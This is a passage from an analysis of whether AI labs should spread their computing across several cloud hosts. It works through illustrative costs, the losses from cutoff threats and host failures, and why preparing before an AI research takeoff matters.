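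Suppose the lab with four hosts gets 5 percent less work out of its $36 billion a year of computing and employs 200 extra engineers at $1 million each. Using four hosts then costs it about $2 billion extra a year. If the only benefit were avoiding the $11 billion payment in the example, this would be worthwhile only if the lab expected such a threat at least once every five or six years. Nothing in the record suggests that threats are that common, although companies may keep them quiet.

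The calculation is very different in a takeoff. If a month of research were worth $60 billion, a host that threatened a cutoff could win $83 billion from a lab with one host and $13 billion from a lab with four. The insurance would then save the lab $70 billion per threat, which would justify its cost if the chance of a threat were about 3 percent a year.

Using more hosts does not reduce the average loss from cutoffs unrelated to bargaining, such as those caused by a host's bankruptcy. If each host is equally likely to fail, a lab with four hosts can expect four times as many cutoffs as a lab with one, each causing a quarter of the loss. But a lab with a seven-week lead can stay ahead through a one-month stall and not through a four-month one, so it should still prefer the smaller losses.

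Using several hosts protects a lab only partly. Anthropic warned investors that its other sites might not be able to make up for the loss of a large facility, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Four hosts also give less protection than they seem to if only one has a cluster that can run the lab's main training job. For some labs, a tested port of the training software and a copy of the newest checkpoint elsewhere may protect more than a contract with a fourth host.

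A lab loses much less by preparing for a cutoff before a takeoff, because each month spent on porting or waiting for chips will delay more work once research speeds up. A lab still choosing between hosts can ask for a year's notice of a cutoff, a right to retrieve its data and limits on price rises. Once it depends on one host, it has much less to offer in return for such terms, and the host may take the request as a sign that the lab plans to leave.
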